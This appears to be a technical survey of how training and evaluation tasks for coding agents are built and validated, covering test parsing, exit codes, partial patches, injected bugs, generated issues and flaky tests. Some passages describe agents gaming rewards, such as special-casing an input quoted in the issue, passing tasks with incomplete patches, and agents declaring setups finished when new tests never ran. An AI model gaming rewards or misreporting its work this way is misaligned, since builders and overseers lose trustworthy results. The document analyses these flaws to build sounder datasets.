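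SWE-rebench V2 draws on too many projects to write the parsers by hand, so a language model writes one for each repository from the log of a run that finished without infrastructure errors. If the parser cannot read the repository's other logs, the model writes a new one from further examples, up to five times. One or two parsers are enough for most repositories, but C and C++ projects often need more because they use several test runners with different output.

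Wang and colleagues use fixed patterns to parse the output of common test runners, and have a model write a parser only when the patterns fail. To check the parser, they have a model change an assertion so that a test must fail, and they accept the parser only if it reports the failure. This catches parsers that report every test as passed, which would look correct on a project whose tests all pass. Without the model-written parsers, the final dataset would lose about 16% of its 11,133 tasks, or roughly 1,800.

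Many test runners can also write a structured report, usually in an XML format that began with JUnit, a Java testing tool. The entry for the failing test in the example might look like this:

```xml
<testcase classname="tests.test_duration" name="test_space_between_units">
  <failure message="assert 3600 == 5400"/>
</testcase>
```

The format marks where each test name begins and ends, so spaces in names cause no trouble. It also records failures and errors in separate elements, which helps with the ambiguity described above. If the second run crashes before writing its report, the pipeline may read the first run's report instead. Deleting the old report before each run prevents this.

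### One exit code for the whole run

A pipeline can avoid parsers altogether by using the exit code, the number that every program returns when it ends. Test runners return 0 if all tests passed and another number if not. In SWE-Factory, an agent adds two lines to the test script after the test command:

```bash
pytest tests/test_duration.py
rc=$?
echo "TEST_EXIT_CODE=$rc"
```

The second line stores the exit code, and the third prints it next to a marker that is easy to find in the log. The pipeline keeps the task if the exit code is nonzero before the gold patch and 0 after it. If the marker is missing, the pipeline records an error. OpenSWE uses the same method.

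*SWE-Factory* compares this method with human labels. Agents using three language models produced 1,217 setups from the same 671 issues, so one issue can appear up to three times. The researchers obtained logs from before and after the gold patch for 1,201 of the setups. Three of the researchers read every log, labeled it as a pass or a fail, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| | Researchers: valid | Researchers: invalid |
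|---|---|---|
| Exit codes: valid | 923 | 0 |
| Exit codes: invalid | 16 | 262 |

The exit-code check accepted 923 of the 939 tasks that the researchers labeled valid (98.3%) and none that they labeled invalid. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.99.

All 16 misses came from errors in the test scripts. In four, the agent had written the marker incorrectly. In the other 12, it had included the command `set -e`, which ends a script as soon as any command fails. When a test failed on the buggy code, as it should, the script stopped before printing the marker. Both mistakes are easy to find with a text search.

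The result is good evidence that exit codes match what a person sees in a log. But the exit code and the researchers' label each describe a whole run, so comparing them cannot measure what is lost by ignoring individual tests. In the five-test example, the exit code is still nonzero after the fix because `test_local_time` and `test_trailing_text` fail, so the pipeline discards the task even though it has two fail-to-pass tests. A researcher who labels the log from after the fix as a fail agrees with the exit code, so the comparison counts the lost task as a correct rejection. Some of the 262 rejected setups may be tasks of this kind.

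This loss grows with the number of tests. In a suite of 2,000 tests, one test that always fails makes the exit code useless for every task from that project. SWE-smith accepts projects in which up to a fifth of the existing tests fail, and most of those would yield no tasks if validation relied on exit codes. Which tests to run and how to read their results therefore depend on each other. SWE-Factory and OpenSWE can use exit codes because they run only selected test files. SWE-rebench V2 runs the full suite, so it needs a result for each test.

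For targeted runs, relying on the exit code avoids misparsed test names and requires the gold patch to pass every test that ran. The builder should store the number itself rather than just whether it is 0. Pytest returns 1 when tests fail, 2 when an error interrupts the run, and 5 when it finds no tests, so the builder can at least tell a failing test from a failed import.

The standard reward needs only one bit per rollout, which an exit code supplies. A reward that weights some tests more than others, such as the one Xu and colleagues tried, requires a separate result for each test.

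### Patches that apply only in part

Both runs depend on the patches being applied completely. A patch consists of hunks, which are blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them to show where the change belongs. The standard command, `git apply`, requires these unchanged lines to match the source file and changes nothing if any hunk does not fit. One model-written patch in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) failed because it contained a single blank line missing from the source file. Another failed because its file paths lacked the usual prefixes. A wrong line count in a hunk's header also leads to rejection, according to *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). The agent described there recalculates the counts and tests the patch with `git apply --check`, which reports problems without changing any files.

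Strictness helps here because a rejected patch produces an error message, while more permissive methods can leave a patch half applied. The older `patch` program applies the hunks that fit and saves the rest in a separate file. It also accepts hunks whose surrounding lines match only roughly, and may insert a change in the wrong place. Even `git apply` ignores changes to files outside the current subdirectory when a script runs it from one, and still returns 0.

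Suppose the gold patch for the library changes two files, but only the fix to `parse_duration` is applied. In the second run, `test_space_between_units` passes, while `test_parse_list` still ends in an error and is excluded from grading. The task passes the two-run check with one fail-to-pass test instead of two, so an agent can ignore the request for `parse_list` and still get full reward. The effect is similar if part of the test patch is missing, because the missing tests never run.

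A patch can also fail to apply at all without anyone noticing if the script does not check for it, because a shell script by default continues after a failed command and runs the tests on unchanged code. In *SWE-Factory*, 44 of the 671 issues had test patches with binary files. When the researchers turned off the step that recovers the missing files, `git apply` rejected these patches and the new tests were never added. None of the 44 became a valid task with any of the three models, yet the agents declared between 22 and 28 of the setups finished, depending on the model. They judged a setup by whether the tests passed with the gold patch, and the old tests presumably did. Comparing the runs before and after the fix exposed the problem.

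Adding `set -e` would stop the script at a failed patch, but it would also stop it at a failed test, as in the 12 scripts above. It is safer to check the patch command alone:

```bash
git apply gold.patch || exit 99
```

If the patch does not apply, the script ends before it prints the marker, and the pipeline records an error instead of a test failure. The marker does not show whether `git apply` skipped any files. To check for skipped files, the builder can compare the files that changed in the container with those in the patch.

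### How many candidates survive

The counts for SWE-rebench V2 show how few pull requests become tasks:

| Stage | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| With changes to tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| In repositories that pass the filters | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| With at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
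| After filtering the issue text | 32,079 | 3,617 |

More than nine in ten pull requests with tests have no linked issue. Badertdinov and colleagues use some of these in their additional set of 120,000 tasks, where a language model writes the problem statement from the pull request's description and patch.

Only 7% of the 583,809 candidates end up with a fail-to-pass test. Most of the others are lost before the two-run check, because setup succeeds in only about a fifth of the repositories and candidates can't be tested without it. If the candidates were spread evenly across repositories, the 4,006 repositories that yielded tasks would have had about 108,000 of them, and 38% of those would have passed. This is a rough estimate because the true distribution is uneven.

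The first SWE-rebench supports the same conclusion. It turned about 153,400 candidates into 21,336 tasks, a yield of 14%, although its requirements for the tests were stricter. It covered only Python, where installation tends to be easier, and the pipeline could try up to three installation recipes per task. Its setup worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

The last stage removes another 9,270 tasks, or 22% of those that had passed the two-run check, because at least one of three language models judged the issue too unclear to implement.

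## Checking injected bugs and generated tests

Pipelines that mine pull requests lose most candidates because they never get the project running. Injecting bugs avoids this loss because the builder adds the fault to a project whose container already works. In SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues kept 50,137 of 100,074 candidate bugs (50.1%), while SWE-rebench V2 kept 7% of its candidates.

### The two-run check in reverse

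For an injected bug, the check starts from the fixed code:

1. Run the project's tests on the working code and record which ones pass.
2. Apply the bug to a fresh copy.
3. Run the same tests again.
4. Keep the bug if at least one test that passed now fails.
5. Store the reversal of the bug as the gold patch.

The grading tests fall into the same two groups as they do for a mined task. The agent starts from the buggy code, and the gold patch restores the clean code exactly.

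With injected bugs, the builder has no pull request to split and no test patch to apply, and one test run on the clean code can serve every bug in that repository. But all the grading tests are already in the project, so an agent can run the test suite and see which tests fail. Yang and colleagues leave these tests in place, and give the agent's access to them as one reason their tasks suit training better than evaluation.

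To see which bugs survive, suppose that the repaired `parse_duration` splits its text into pairs such as ("1", "h") and passes them to this function:

```python
def total_seconds(parts):
    seconds = {"s": 1, "m": 60, "h": 3600, "d": 86400}
    total = 0
    for number, unit in parts:
        total += int(number) * seconds[unit]
    return total
```

The library tests "1h 30m" and "45m". Four candidate bugs give these results:

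| Change | "1h 30m" | "45m" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total +=` becomes `total =` | Fail | Pass | Keep |
| Swap the two sides of the multiplication | Pass | Pass | Discard: the program behaves as before |
| 86400 becomes 86401 | Pass | Pass | Discard: a real bug, but no test uses days |
| Delete `return total` | Fail | Fail | Keep, although the fault is obvious |

The check sets no upper limit on the damage a bug can do, so it accepts the last bug as well as the first. It would also accept a syntax error that stops the whole library from loading.

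### Five ways to make a bug

Yang and colleagues used five methods.

*LM Modify* shows a language model a working function and asks it to introduce a subtle logical error. The prompt suggests three kinds of mistake, such as shifting a loop boundary by one, drawn at random from a longer list. It forbids syntax errors. It also forbids comments, because the model tended to use them to label the bug.

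*LM Rewrite* deletes the body of a function and prompts the model to rewrite it from the signature, the description and the rest of the file. The prompt contains no instruction to add a bug, so any bug is an unintentional mistake by the model.

*Procedural edits* need no language model. A program parses a function into a syntax tree, in which each loop, condition and operator is a node. It applies one of 13 fixed changes, such as deleting a loop, swapping the two branches of an `if` statement, or changing a plus to a minus, and then converts the tree back into code.

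*Combined bugs* merge several bugs that have each passed the check, usually two to four from one file or two to five from one subdirectory. The agent must fix the code in more than one place.

*Reversed pull requests* are historical bugs that a model recreates in the current code. Git can undo a patch mechanically, but this usually failed because the surrounding code had changed.

| Method | Candidates | Kept | Yield | Cost per candidate | Median fail-to-pass tests |
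|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 31,950 | 17,887 | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 4 |
| LM Rewrite | 11,908 | 4,173 | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 4 |
| Procedural edits | 38,866 | 15,641 | 40.2% | 0¢ | 7 |
| Combined bugs | 10,416 | 10,092 | 96.9% | 0¢ | 15 |
| Reversed pull requests | 6,934 | 2,344 | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 3 |

The 96.9% yield for combined bugs is weak evidence of how well the method works, because each of the individual bugs had already broken a test. Excluding combined bugs lowers the overall yield from 50.1% to about 45%.

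### Why candidates fail

A candidate that breaks no test either changes untested code or is not a bug. The yields of the individual procedural edits partly reflect the second cause. Shuffling the order of methods in a class produced 47 tasks from 2,504 attempts, under 2%, because Python code rarely depends on that order. Swapping operands produced tasks in 23% of attempts, and exchanging the branches of an `if` statement did so in 49%. LM Rewrite also loses a candidate whenever the model writes a correct function, so its yield should fall as models improve.

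In LM Modify, the model tries to add a bug, but 44% of the candidates still fail validation, probably mainly because tests don't cover the changed code. Yields also vary between projects, from below 25% in ten repositories to above 75% in 27. Yang and colleagues generally found lower yields where tests covered less of the code.

Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django, a web framework, by reversing pull requests that had each come with a test that detected the bug. They succeeded with 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same tests as the original. The 33.8% yield on ordinary pull requests therefore also seems to reflect missing tests more than failure to undo the change.

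Yang and colleagues also discard any bug that makes a test run take longer than two minutes. Even with this limit, testing 100,000 candidates could take more than 3,300 machine hours. The limit mainly affects bugs that make a program hang, for example when a procedural edit deletes the line that advances a loop counter. A hang is a real fault, but it would make a slow training task because every unsuccessful attempt would occupy a machine until the time ran out. The resulting dataset contains few hangs and few severe slowdowns.

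Where tests do exist, injected bugs break a much larger share of them than mined tasks do. SWE-bench has 11 tasks from Flask, another web framework, and together they break 15 of the 207 tests involved. Yang and colleagues used LM Modify to make 267 tasks from a later version of Flask, and together these break 422 of 474 tests. Developers add most tests alongside working code and rarely merge a change that makes them fail, so few historical bugs trigger them.

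### High yield and weak training data

LM Modify has the highest yield of the single-edit methods. Yang and colleagues tested whether its tasks are also the most useful. They drew 1,000 tasks at random for each of four methods, had a language model write all the issues, and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt every task. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the successful trajectories from each method. To keep the training sets the same size, they used 507 trajectories per method, the number available for LM Rewrite.

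| Method | Successful trajectories | Trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | 802 | 5.7% (± 1.5) |
| LM Rewrite | 507 | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
| Procedural edits | 745 | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| Reversed pull requests | 557 | 9.2% (± 1.7) |

LM Modify produced the weakest model, which scored 3.5 points below the one from reversed pull requests, a gap of about 17 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The two reported ranges, 4.2 to 7.2 and 7.5 to 10.9, do not quite overlap. If each benchmark task is treated as an independent trial, the gap is roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The other three methods scored within 0.6 points, or three tasks, of one another, which is too close to rank them from this experiment.

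Claude solved 80% of LM Modify's bugs, but another experiment by Yang and colleagues counts against the explanation that these bugs are too simple. They used a trained model to rate the difficulty of tasks and built four training sets of 500 trajectories, from mostly easy to mostly hard. The resulting scores were 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. How closely a bug resembles those in the benchmark may matter more. Reversed pull requests have an advantage on SWE-bench because it also consists of historical fixes, and a different kind of benchmark might favor another method.

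Because the training sets were the same size, the comparison also leaves out LM Modify's advantage in quantity. From 1,000 candidates, LM Modify would yield about 560 tasks and 450 successful trajectories, while reversed pull requests would yield about 340 and 190. It is not known whether the extra trajectories would make up for their lower value.

Yield also has little effect on the total cost. At a yield of 33.8%, a finished task from a reversed pull request costs about 16 cents in model calls before anyone writes the issue, compared with 0.7 cents for LM Modify. Yang and colleagues allowed Claude to spend up to $2 per attempt. If attempts cost close to that limit, saving 15 cents on the bug is a poor reason to accept less useful training data. For their final dataset, they had Claude attempt every task from LM Rewrite and reversed pull requests.

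### Choosing tested code before injecting

Later pipelines try to avoid untested code from the start. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, first run a project's tests and record which functions each test involves. If $\Gamma(t)$ is the set of functions linked to test $t$, then the pipeline injects bugs only into

$$S = \bigcup_{t \,\in\, T} \Gamma(t),$$

where $T$ is the set of tests it has selected. The model that writes the bug sees both the function and the relevant tests, so it can aim at behavior that a test checks.

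On 25 repositories, changing both the choice of functions and the information given to the model raised the share of candidates that became usable tasks from 35.0% (20,638 of 59,002) to 50.7% (24,995 of 49,318). Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot show which helped more.

The 50.7% is not directly comparable to SWE-smith's 56.0% for LM Modify, because Han and colleagues ask for more than one broken test. Their rule has four parts:

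- The container must build and run reliably.
- The bug must cause a reproducible fail-to-pass test without making the whole project unusable.
- The issue must match the failure and must not give away the repair.
- The task must be neither trivial nor unstable.

The second and fourth conditions would exclude the syntax error and the missing `return` from the example. Across 77 repositories, about 60,000 of 140,000 candidates met all four conditions.

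Mapping the tests first avoids wasted attempts, but it doesn't add tests for untested code. A bug in the handling of days would still never become a task, and a function with one superficial test counts as covered.

### Training a model on reversed fixes

Building millions of tasks requires reusing the same files many times, and a general model prompted repeatedly for a bug tends to produce the same few. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write bugs. They collected 13,407 historical fixes from 688 repositories and reversed them, so that the model learns to take the complete fixed file and output the patch that restores the old bug. Given a new file, it proposes a similar kind of bug.

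In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes a change in words, and another model follows that description as an ordinary editing instruction, without being told that the result should be a bug.

Both versions accept a bug only if it makes at least one previously passing test fail. The pipeline makes up to five attempts per file and stops at the first success. Chen and colleagues also had people reject trivial changes, such as replacing code with `return None`. By this measure, SWE-at-Scale found a usable bug for 72.6% of its targets and SWE-at-Scale+ for 94.0%. The best version of LM Rewrite reached 72.2%.

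Comparing these figures with SWE-smith's yields makes them look much more impressive than they are, because SWE-smith's yields count single attempts. A method that succeeds on 35% of independent attempts would find a bug within five attempts 88% of the time.

The evidence on repetition is stronger. Chen and colleagues generated 200 candidates for each of 50 files, 10,000 in all. Of these, 4,749 were usable, and 4,192 of the usable ones (88.27%) were distinct. With LM Modify, 44.1% of the candidates were usable and 61.74% of those were distinct, or about 2,700 distinct bugs from the same number of attempts.

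They also measured the variety of bug types within a file by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of usable bugs that belong to type $k$. If all bugs are of one type, $H$ is 0, and if four types are equally common, it is 2. The average over the 50 files was 2.06 for SWE-at-Scale and 1.22 for LM Modify.

This variety comes with a lower yield. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. As Chen and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the share of usable candidates fell from 69.0% to 23.4%. Variety peaked at a temperature of 0.6 and then fell, so a builder gains nothing from going higher.

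The tasks are hard for current agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 91.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 48.5% of SWE-at-Scale and 33.2% of SWE-at-Scale+. Solve rates can be low because the bugs are demanding or because the issues leave out something the tests require. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, harder tasks did not train better models. Three engineers also compared each synthetic bug with a real one from the same code. In 61.2% of the comparisons with SWE-at-Scale+ bugs, the majority judged the synthetic bug more likely to come up in practice. A synthetic bug cannot be more authentic than a real one, so this result mostly shows that experienced engineers cannot easily tell them apart.

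### Acceptance rules in large pipelines

*SWE-Hub* (2026), from Baidu's Qianfan team, describes a production system that applies the same basic rule, requiring at least one test to go from pass to fail. Its main additions help it scale. Each candidate gets its own temporary container, so a leftover build file from one bug cannot affect the next, and a cluster can test many bugs at once. A parser that handles many programming languages locates the loops, conditions and operators to change. To add a language, a developer writes a configuration file instead of new injection code.

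*SWE-Hub* acknowledges the rule's limits. A flipped comparison satisfies it but teaches an agent little, and an edit inside one function usually causes a failure close by. A separate component, Bug Agent, therefore looks for changes whose effects appear elsewhere in the project. It picks code that other parts of the project depend on, then rewrites it to break an assumption made by the callers, using a plausible pretext such as a performance improvement. In the `parse_duration` library, for example, the rewritten code might return a decimal number instead of an integer, which would break only the scheduler. The same rule applies to these bugs, and at least one test must fail.

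The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes a pipeline that produced roughly 800,000 tasks. The pipeline starts from collections that already have containers and tests, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, and injects bugs in more than nine programming languages using model rewrites and fixed rules. It keeps a bug only if existing tests fail and reverting the patch resolves the failure.

The second condition adds a third run to a pipeline that already runs the tests on clean code. Although the reverted code should match the clean code, this run catches failures that persist after the bug is removed. If the database crashed during the second run and stayed down, the tests still fail on the reverted code, and the pipeline rejects the candidate. The third run offers little protection against random failures. A test that fails at random once in ten runs will look like a fail-to-pass test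 in 9% of cases with two runs and in 8.1% with three.

The Qwen team also removes the test files that the bug breaks, so that the agent cannot simply run them to find the fault.

### Tests written by a model

All these pipelines depend on tests that developers have written, and those tests may miss the worst bugs. *SWE-Hub* suggests generating a new test whenever a plausible injected bug causes no existing test to fail. The new test would have to fail on the buggy code and pass on the clean code.

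Jain and colleagues had already used a similar method for mined commits in R2E-Gym. When a commit has no tests, a language model reads the fix and writes some, which then go through the same two-run check as developers' tests.

The two-run check gives weaker evidence about a generated test than about a developer's test. A developer who adds a test with a fix records what the change was supposed to achieve. A model that has the fix in front of it needs only some difference between the two versions, and almost any change in behavior provides one. Suppose that a commit repairs `parse_duration` by adding a helper function, and the model writes this test:

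```python
def test_strip_spaces():
    assert _strip_spaces("1h 30m") == "1h30m"
```

The test fails on the old code, where the helper does not exist, and passes on the new code. But it is too strict, because a correct fix that handles spaces in any other way gets 0.

The fix may also be wrong. Suppose the commit accidentally makes `parse_duration("90")` return 0 instead of raising an error for the missing unit. A model that treats the new code as correct could write a test that requires 0. This test would pass the two-run check, and the agent would earn its reward for copying the developers' mistake.

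Injected bugs are less prone to this problem when the tests are the project's own. Developers wrote those tests before the bug existed, so they are independent evidence of the intended behavior. But because the tests weren't written to target the bug, they may check the broken function only incidentally, and the audit of SWE-smith's passing trajectories found several hundred wrong fixes.

### When the issue comes from the failing test

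Yang and colleagues generate the issue text for an injected bug by giving a language model the bug patch, the output of the failing tests and the source of one randomly chosen failing test. They ask for an issue that contains code to reproduce the problem. For a commit, Jain and colleagues supply the commit message, the patch, the failing tests and the results from both versions of the code, because they found that issues written from the patch alone were often too generic. They ask the model to include a short piece of test code without naming the test or revealing the solution.

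This procedure is circular because, in R2E-Gym's fully generated tasks, the model derives the test from the patch and the issue from both, so all three agree whether or not the patch is right. In the example of "90", the issue would include the claim that the function "should return 0", and a reviewer who compared the issue with the test would find that they match. In an ordinary mined task, a user describes the problem before the fix exists, and the developer's test is a partly separate description of what the code should do, so a reviewer can notice if the two disagree.

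Because of this circularity, the agent can also learn from the issue what the grader will check. If the issue quotes the failing input "1h 30m" and the expected value 5,400, and the test for that input is the only fail-to-pass test, an agent can get full reward by special-casing that input. A user's report can quote the same example, but here the prompt calls for it. The risk is lower when a bug breaks many tests, as combined bugs usually do.

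Having many failing tests creates the opposite risk, that the issue covers only some of them. Jain and colleagues tell the model to focus on the most informative failure or a few representative ones, but grading still uses every test. If a combined bug breaks both adding units and handling days, and the issue mentions only the units, an agent that fixes exactly what the issue describes gets 0. SWE-smith's prompt lowers this risk by showing the model the complete bug patch and the output of all the failing tests.

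Some pipelines filter issues after they are written. *SWE-Hub* rejects issues that name the changed function as the cause or propose a repair, and where possible runs the reproduction code to confirm that it works. This makes the issues more like user reports, but the behavior they describe as correct still comes from the tests.

So far, experiments have found no clear loss in training value. Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of issue on the same 600 reversed pull requests, with 259 trajectories in each training set:

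| Issue text | Trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Fixed template | 6.4% (± 1.5) |
| Source and output of a failing test | 7.3% (± 1.9) |
| Written by a language model | 7.7% (± 1.5) |
| Original text from the pull request | 7.8% (± 1.8) |

Jain and colleagues obtained a similar result with a stronger model and 400 trajectories of each kind. Training on real issues gave 28.0% and training on synthetic ones gave 27.8%, a difference of one benchmark task.

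Both comparisons used fine-tuning on successful trajectories from a strong model, which has little need to special-case an input when it can fix the bug. Reinforcement learning rewards any solution that passes the tests, so an issue that reveals the tested input could do more harm there. Even in fine-tuning, using the test itself as the issue changed the model's behavior. The resulting model, whose training tasks already supplied the reproduction, tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 benchmark runs, compared with 379 for the model trained on written issues.

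## Finding and removing flaky tests

A builder usually has to rerun the same code to discover a flaky test. Flaky tests cause builders to accept tasks that measure nothing, and they make correct patches fail during training. Repeated runs help with both problems, but each problem requires repeating a different run.

### Why results change inside a container

The container removes some causes of flakiness entirely. Other causes need an extra setting, and a few remain whatever the builder does.

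| Cause | What happens | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads | A test run installs a newer version than the last run did | The container, if its image holds every package |
| Test order | One test leaves behind a cached value that another needs | A fixed order in the test script |
| Set order | Python orders a set of strings differently in each process | A fixed hash seed, which the image can store |
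| Random numbers | A test draws an unlucky input | A fixed seed in the test |
| Date and time zone | A test fails around midnight or after a clock change | The image can set the time zone but not the date |
| Network | A web service is slow or changes its answer | Replaying recorded answers |
| Threads and timing | Threads finish in a different order, or a timeout expires | Nothing fully, though resource limits help |
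| Directory order | A program reads files in whatever order the file system lists them | Nothing in the image |

The main causes of flakiness differ between datasets. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) discarded 166 unstable SWE-Gym tasks, mostly because of set order, hash randomization or hidden time-zone conversions. Prime Intellect reports in *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) that it dropped 56 of 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks while checking public training sets. Most of those involved timing- or network-sensitive tests of aiohttp and tornado, two Python networking libraries.

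Flakiness may be a bigger problem for pipelines that generate tests than for those that use human-written ones. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that searches code for risky patterns flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as potentially flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written ones. The agent-written tests more often used random values and file access in risky ways. A flag doesn't confirm that a test is flaky, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

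### A task with no real signal

Suppose that the `parse_duration` library has a scheduler test with a tight timeout, which fails in 5% of runs whatever the code does. If the runs are independent and the test fails with probability $q$, it fails before the fix and passes after it with probability $q(1-q)$, or 4.75% here. With $n$ such tests, the probability that at least one looks fail-to-pass is

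$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(1-q)\bigr)^n,$$

which is 62% for 20 tests.

If the pull request also has a real fail-to-pass test, the scheduler test only adds noise to the grading. But if all the new tests already pass on the buggy code, the task passes validation only because of the scheduler test, and an agent that changes nothing gets full reward 95% of the time.

Repeating the run on the buggy code prevents this mistake much better than repeating the run on the fixed code. A real fail-to-pass test fails every time on the buggy code, whereas the scheduler test nearly always passes there. For the 20 tests above, the probabilities are:

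| Runs on the buggy code, all of which must fail | Runs on the fixed code, all of which must pass | Chance that at least one test looks fail-to-pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 58% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.21% |

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) builds tasks from sessions in which Meta's developers worked with a coding assistant. A temporary infrastructure failure could make an unrelated test fail before the change and pass after it, so a language model first removes tests unrelated to the change. The pipeline then runs each remaining test three times without the change and uses only the third result, because setting up the sandbox often makes early runs fail. The test counts as fail-to-pass if the third run fails, unless the log matches a known temporary fault such as a sandbox error. The pipeline assumes that the test passes after the change, since it considers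 only tests whose last run on the main code base passed and that nobody has marked as flaky.

Under this rule, a test with a 5% failure rate that reaches the third run still has about a 5% chance of admission. Requiring all three runs to fail would lower that chance without losing any real fail-to-pass tests, because those fail whether or not the sandbox is ready. The improvement would be smaller than in the table, since some of the warm-up runs fail for reasons unrelated to the test.

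Prime Intellect checks whole tasks for the same problem. It grades each unmodified snapshot several times and drops tasks that earn full reward without a fix. If the scheduler test is a task's only fail-to-pass test, a single grading run detects the problem 95% of the time.

### A correct patch that fails by chance

In the earlier example, a suite of 2,000 tests that each fail once in 10,000 runs rejected 18% of correct patches. A suite of 200 tests that each fail independently once in 1,000 runs has the same rejection rate. When individual tests rarely fail, the rejection rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures per run of the suite, which is 0.2 in both cases.

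In reinforcement learning, these rejections are especially harmful on tasks that the model has already learned. If all ten patches in one of Golubev and colleagues' groups are correct, the group should leave the model unchanged. With an 18% rejection rate, however, the tests reject at least one patch in 86% of such groups. If they reject exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of −3 and the other nine get +0.33. In the earlier group with three passes and seven failures, each failure got only −0.65. A correct patch rejected by chance can therefore be penalized more than a real failure on a harder task.

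Tasks like this are common in some training sets. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 379 of 1,087 audited SWE-Gym tasks in all eight attempts, before any reinforcement learning.

Flaky tests also affect training methods that compare individual rollouts. Li and colleagues return to selected steps of a rollout, have the agent take a different action, and let it continue to the end. They use the difference between the two final rewards as the advantage of the original action. If both final patches are correct but each has an 18% chance of rejection, the rewards differ in 30% of comparisons, and the model trains on noise. The method assumes that the environment behaves the same way each time, so they filter out unstable tasks first.

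### How many runs it takes to find a flaky test

A test that fails with probability $q$ gives $k$ identical results with probability

$$(1-q)^k + q^k,$$

again assuming independent runs. At $q = 0.05$, five runs agree 77% of the time, so they usually miss the problem. Finding such a test with 95% probability takes 59 runs.

The same formula works for a whole task if $q$ is the probability that the gold patch fails at least one test in a given run. For the suite of 200 tests, where $q$ is 18%, three runs in a row will all pass 55% of the time. It takes about 15 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

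Most published pipelines use only a few runs, usually with the gold patch applied:

- For *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 longer tasks, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran the tests with the gold patch several times and dropped any task that did not pass consistently. Human reviewers then checked the tests.
- For *SWE-Bench++*, Wang and colleagues built each environment three times and ran the gold patch three times in separate containers. They kept a task only if the results were identical.
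- Li and colleagues ran the gold patch three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order. They also required identical results. This removed 6.8% of the SWE-Gym candidates and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench.

Three clean runs are weak evidence that a task is stable. A task whose gold patch fails 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all three. The number of discarded tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many unstable ones are left. The real failure rates are unknown, but if every unstable SWE-Gym task failed 18% of the time, like the one in the example, the filter would have removed fewer than half of them, and about 200 would remain among the 2,272 that Li and colleagues kept.

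Changing the seeds and test order between runs can trigger failures that three identical runs would not. But the filter then also discards tasks that would have been stable with a fixed seed and order.

At least two unstable tasks got through the screening for SWE-Bench Pro. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) re-ran tasks from the benchmark in containers without network access. In one task from Teleport, a project written in Go, the gold patch failed one of three runs because the program crashed in background code. The same crash caused one failed run for an agent's patch on that task and one for an agent's patch on another Teleport task. Both patches passed all their other runs. None of the required tests passed in the crashed runs, so formulas that treat tests as independent do not always apply.

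Separate runs are not fully independent either, especially on the same machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) ran 137 Python tests already labeled as flaky 100 times each on a single workstation. Only 45.3% of them both passed and failed during those runs. A test with a constant 5% failure rate would have had a more than 99% chance of doing so. The others must fail very rarely, or only under conditions that the experiment did not reproduce. For example, each test ran alone, so a test that fails only when another test runs first could not fail. Shaker, a tool that puts extra load on the machine to provoke failures, reproduced flakiness in the same share of tests as plain repetition.

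*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) warns of a similar limit in its own data, since repeated runs on one configuration miss tests that fail only with another operating-system version, another language setting or a shortage of resources. Ten runs spread over different machines and times of day may therefore find more flaky tests than 100 consecutive runs on one machine. The runs should also use the same test files, in the same order, as the grading script.

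Detecting flaky tests from their source code does not replace running them. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* evaluated detectors that use this approach on a collection where 2.4% of the tests were flaky, and they found almost none of the flaky tests.

The computing time needed for repeated runs depends on which tests the builder repeats. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes 10,000 runs of the full test suite for each release of Qiskit Terra, a quantum-computing library. The researchers then re-ran only the suspicious tests, and they suggest this approach to save computing time. The builder of a training set can run the full suite a few times and then repeat only the fail-to-pass tests. A typical SWE-bench task has only one such test, and if it takes a second, 59 runs take about a minute.

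### Re-running finished evaluations

Ding and colleagues measured how often stored patches get a different verdict when regraded. They took 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own code and keeps versions that score well on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each evaluation covers a patch that one version of the agent produced for one task. They graded each patch without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. All 11,574 runs finished without a timeout.

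With four processors, only two of the 1,929 patches got mixed verdicts, both for the same task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. Reducing processor time changed the majority verdict only on those two patches, so ordinary flakiness and machine load had very little effect.

Another 23 patches, or 1.2%, got the same verdict in all six runs, but that verdict differed from the archived one. Nine depended on tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not do. Seven differed because the official list of required tests had changed. Ding and colleagues could not explain the last seven, which all came from one Django task.

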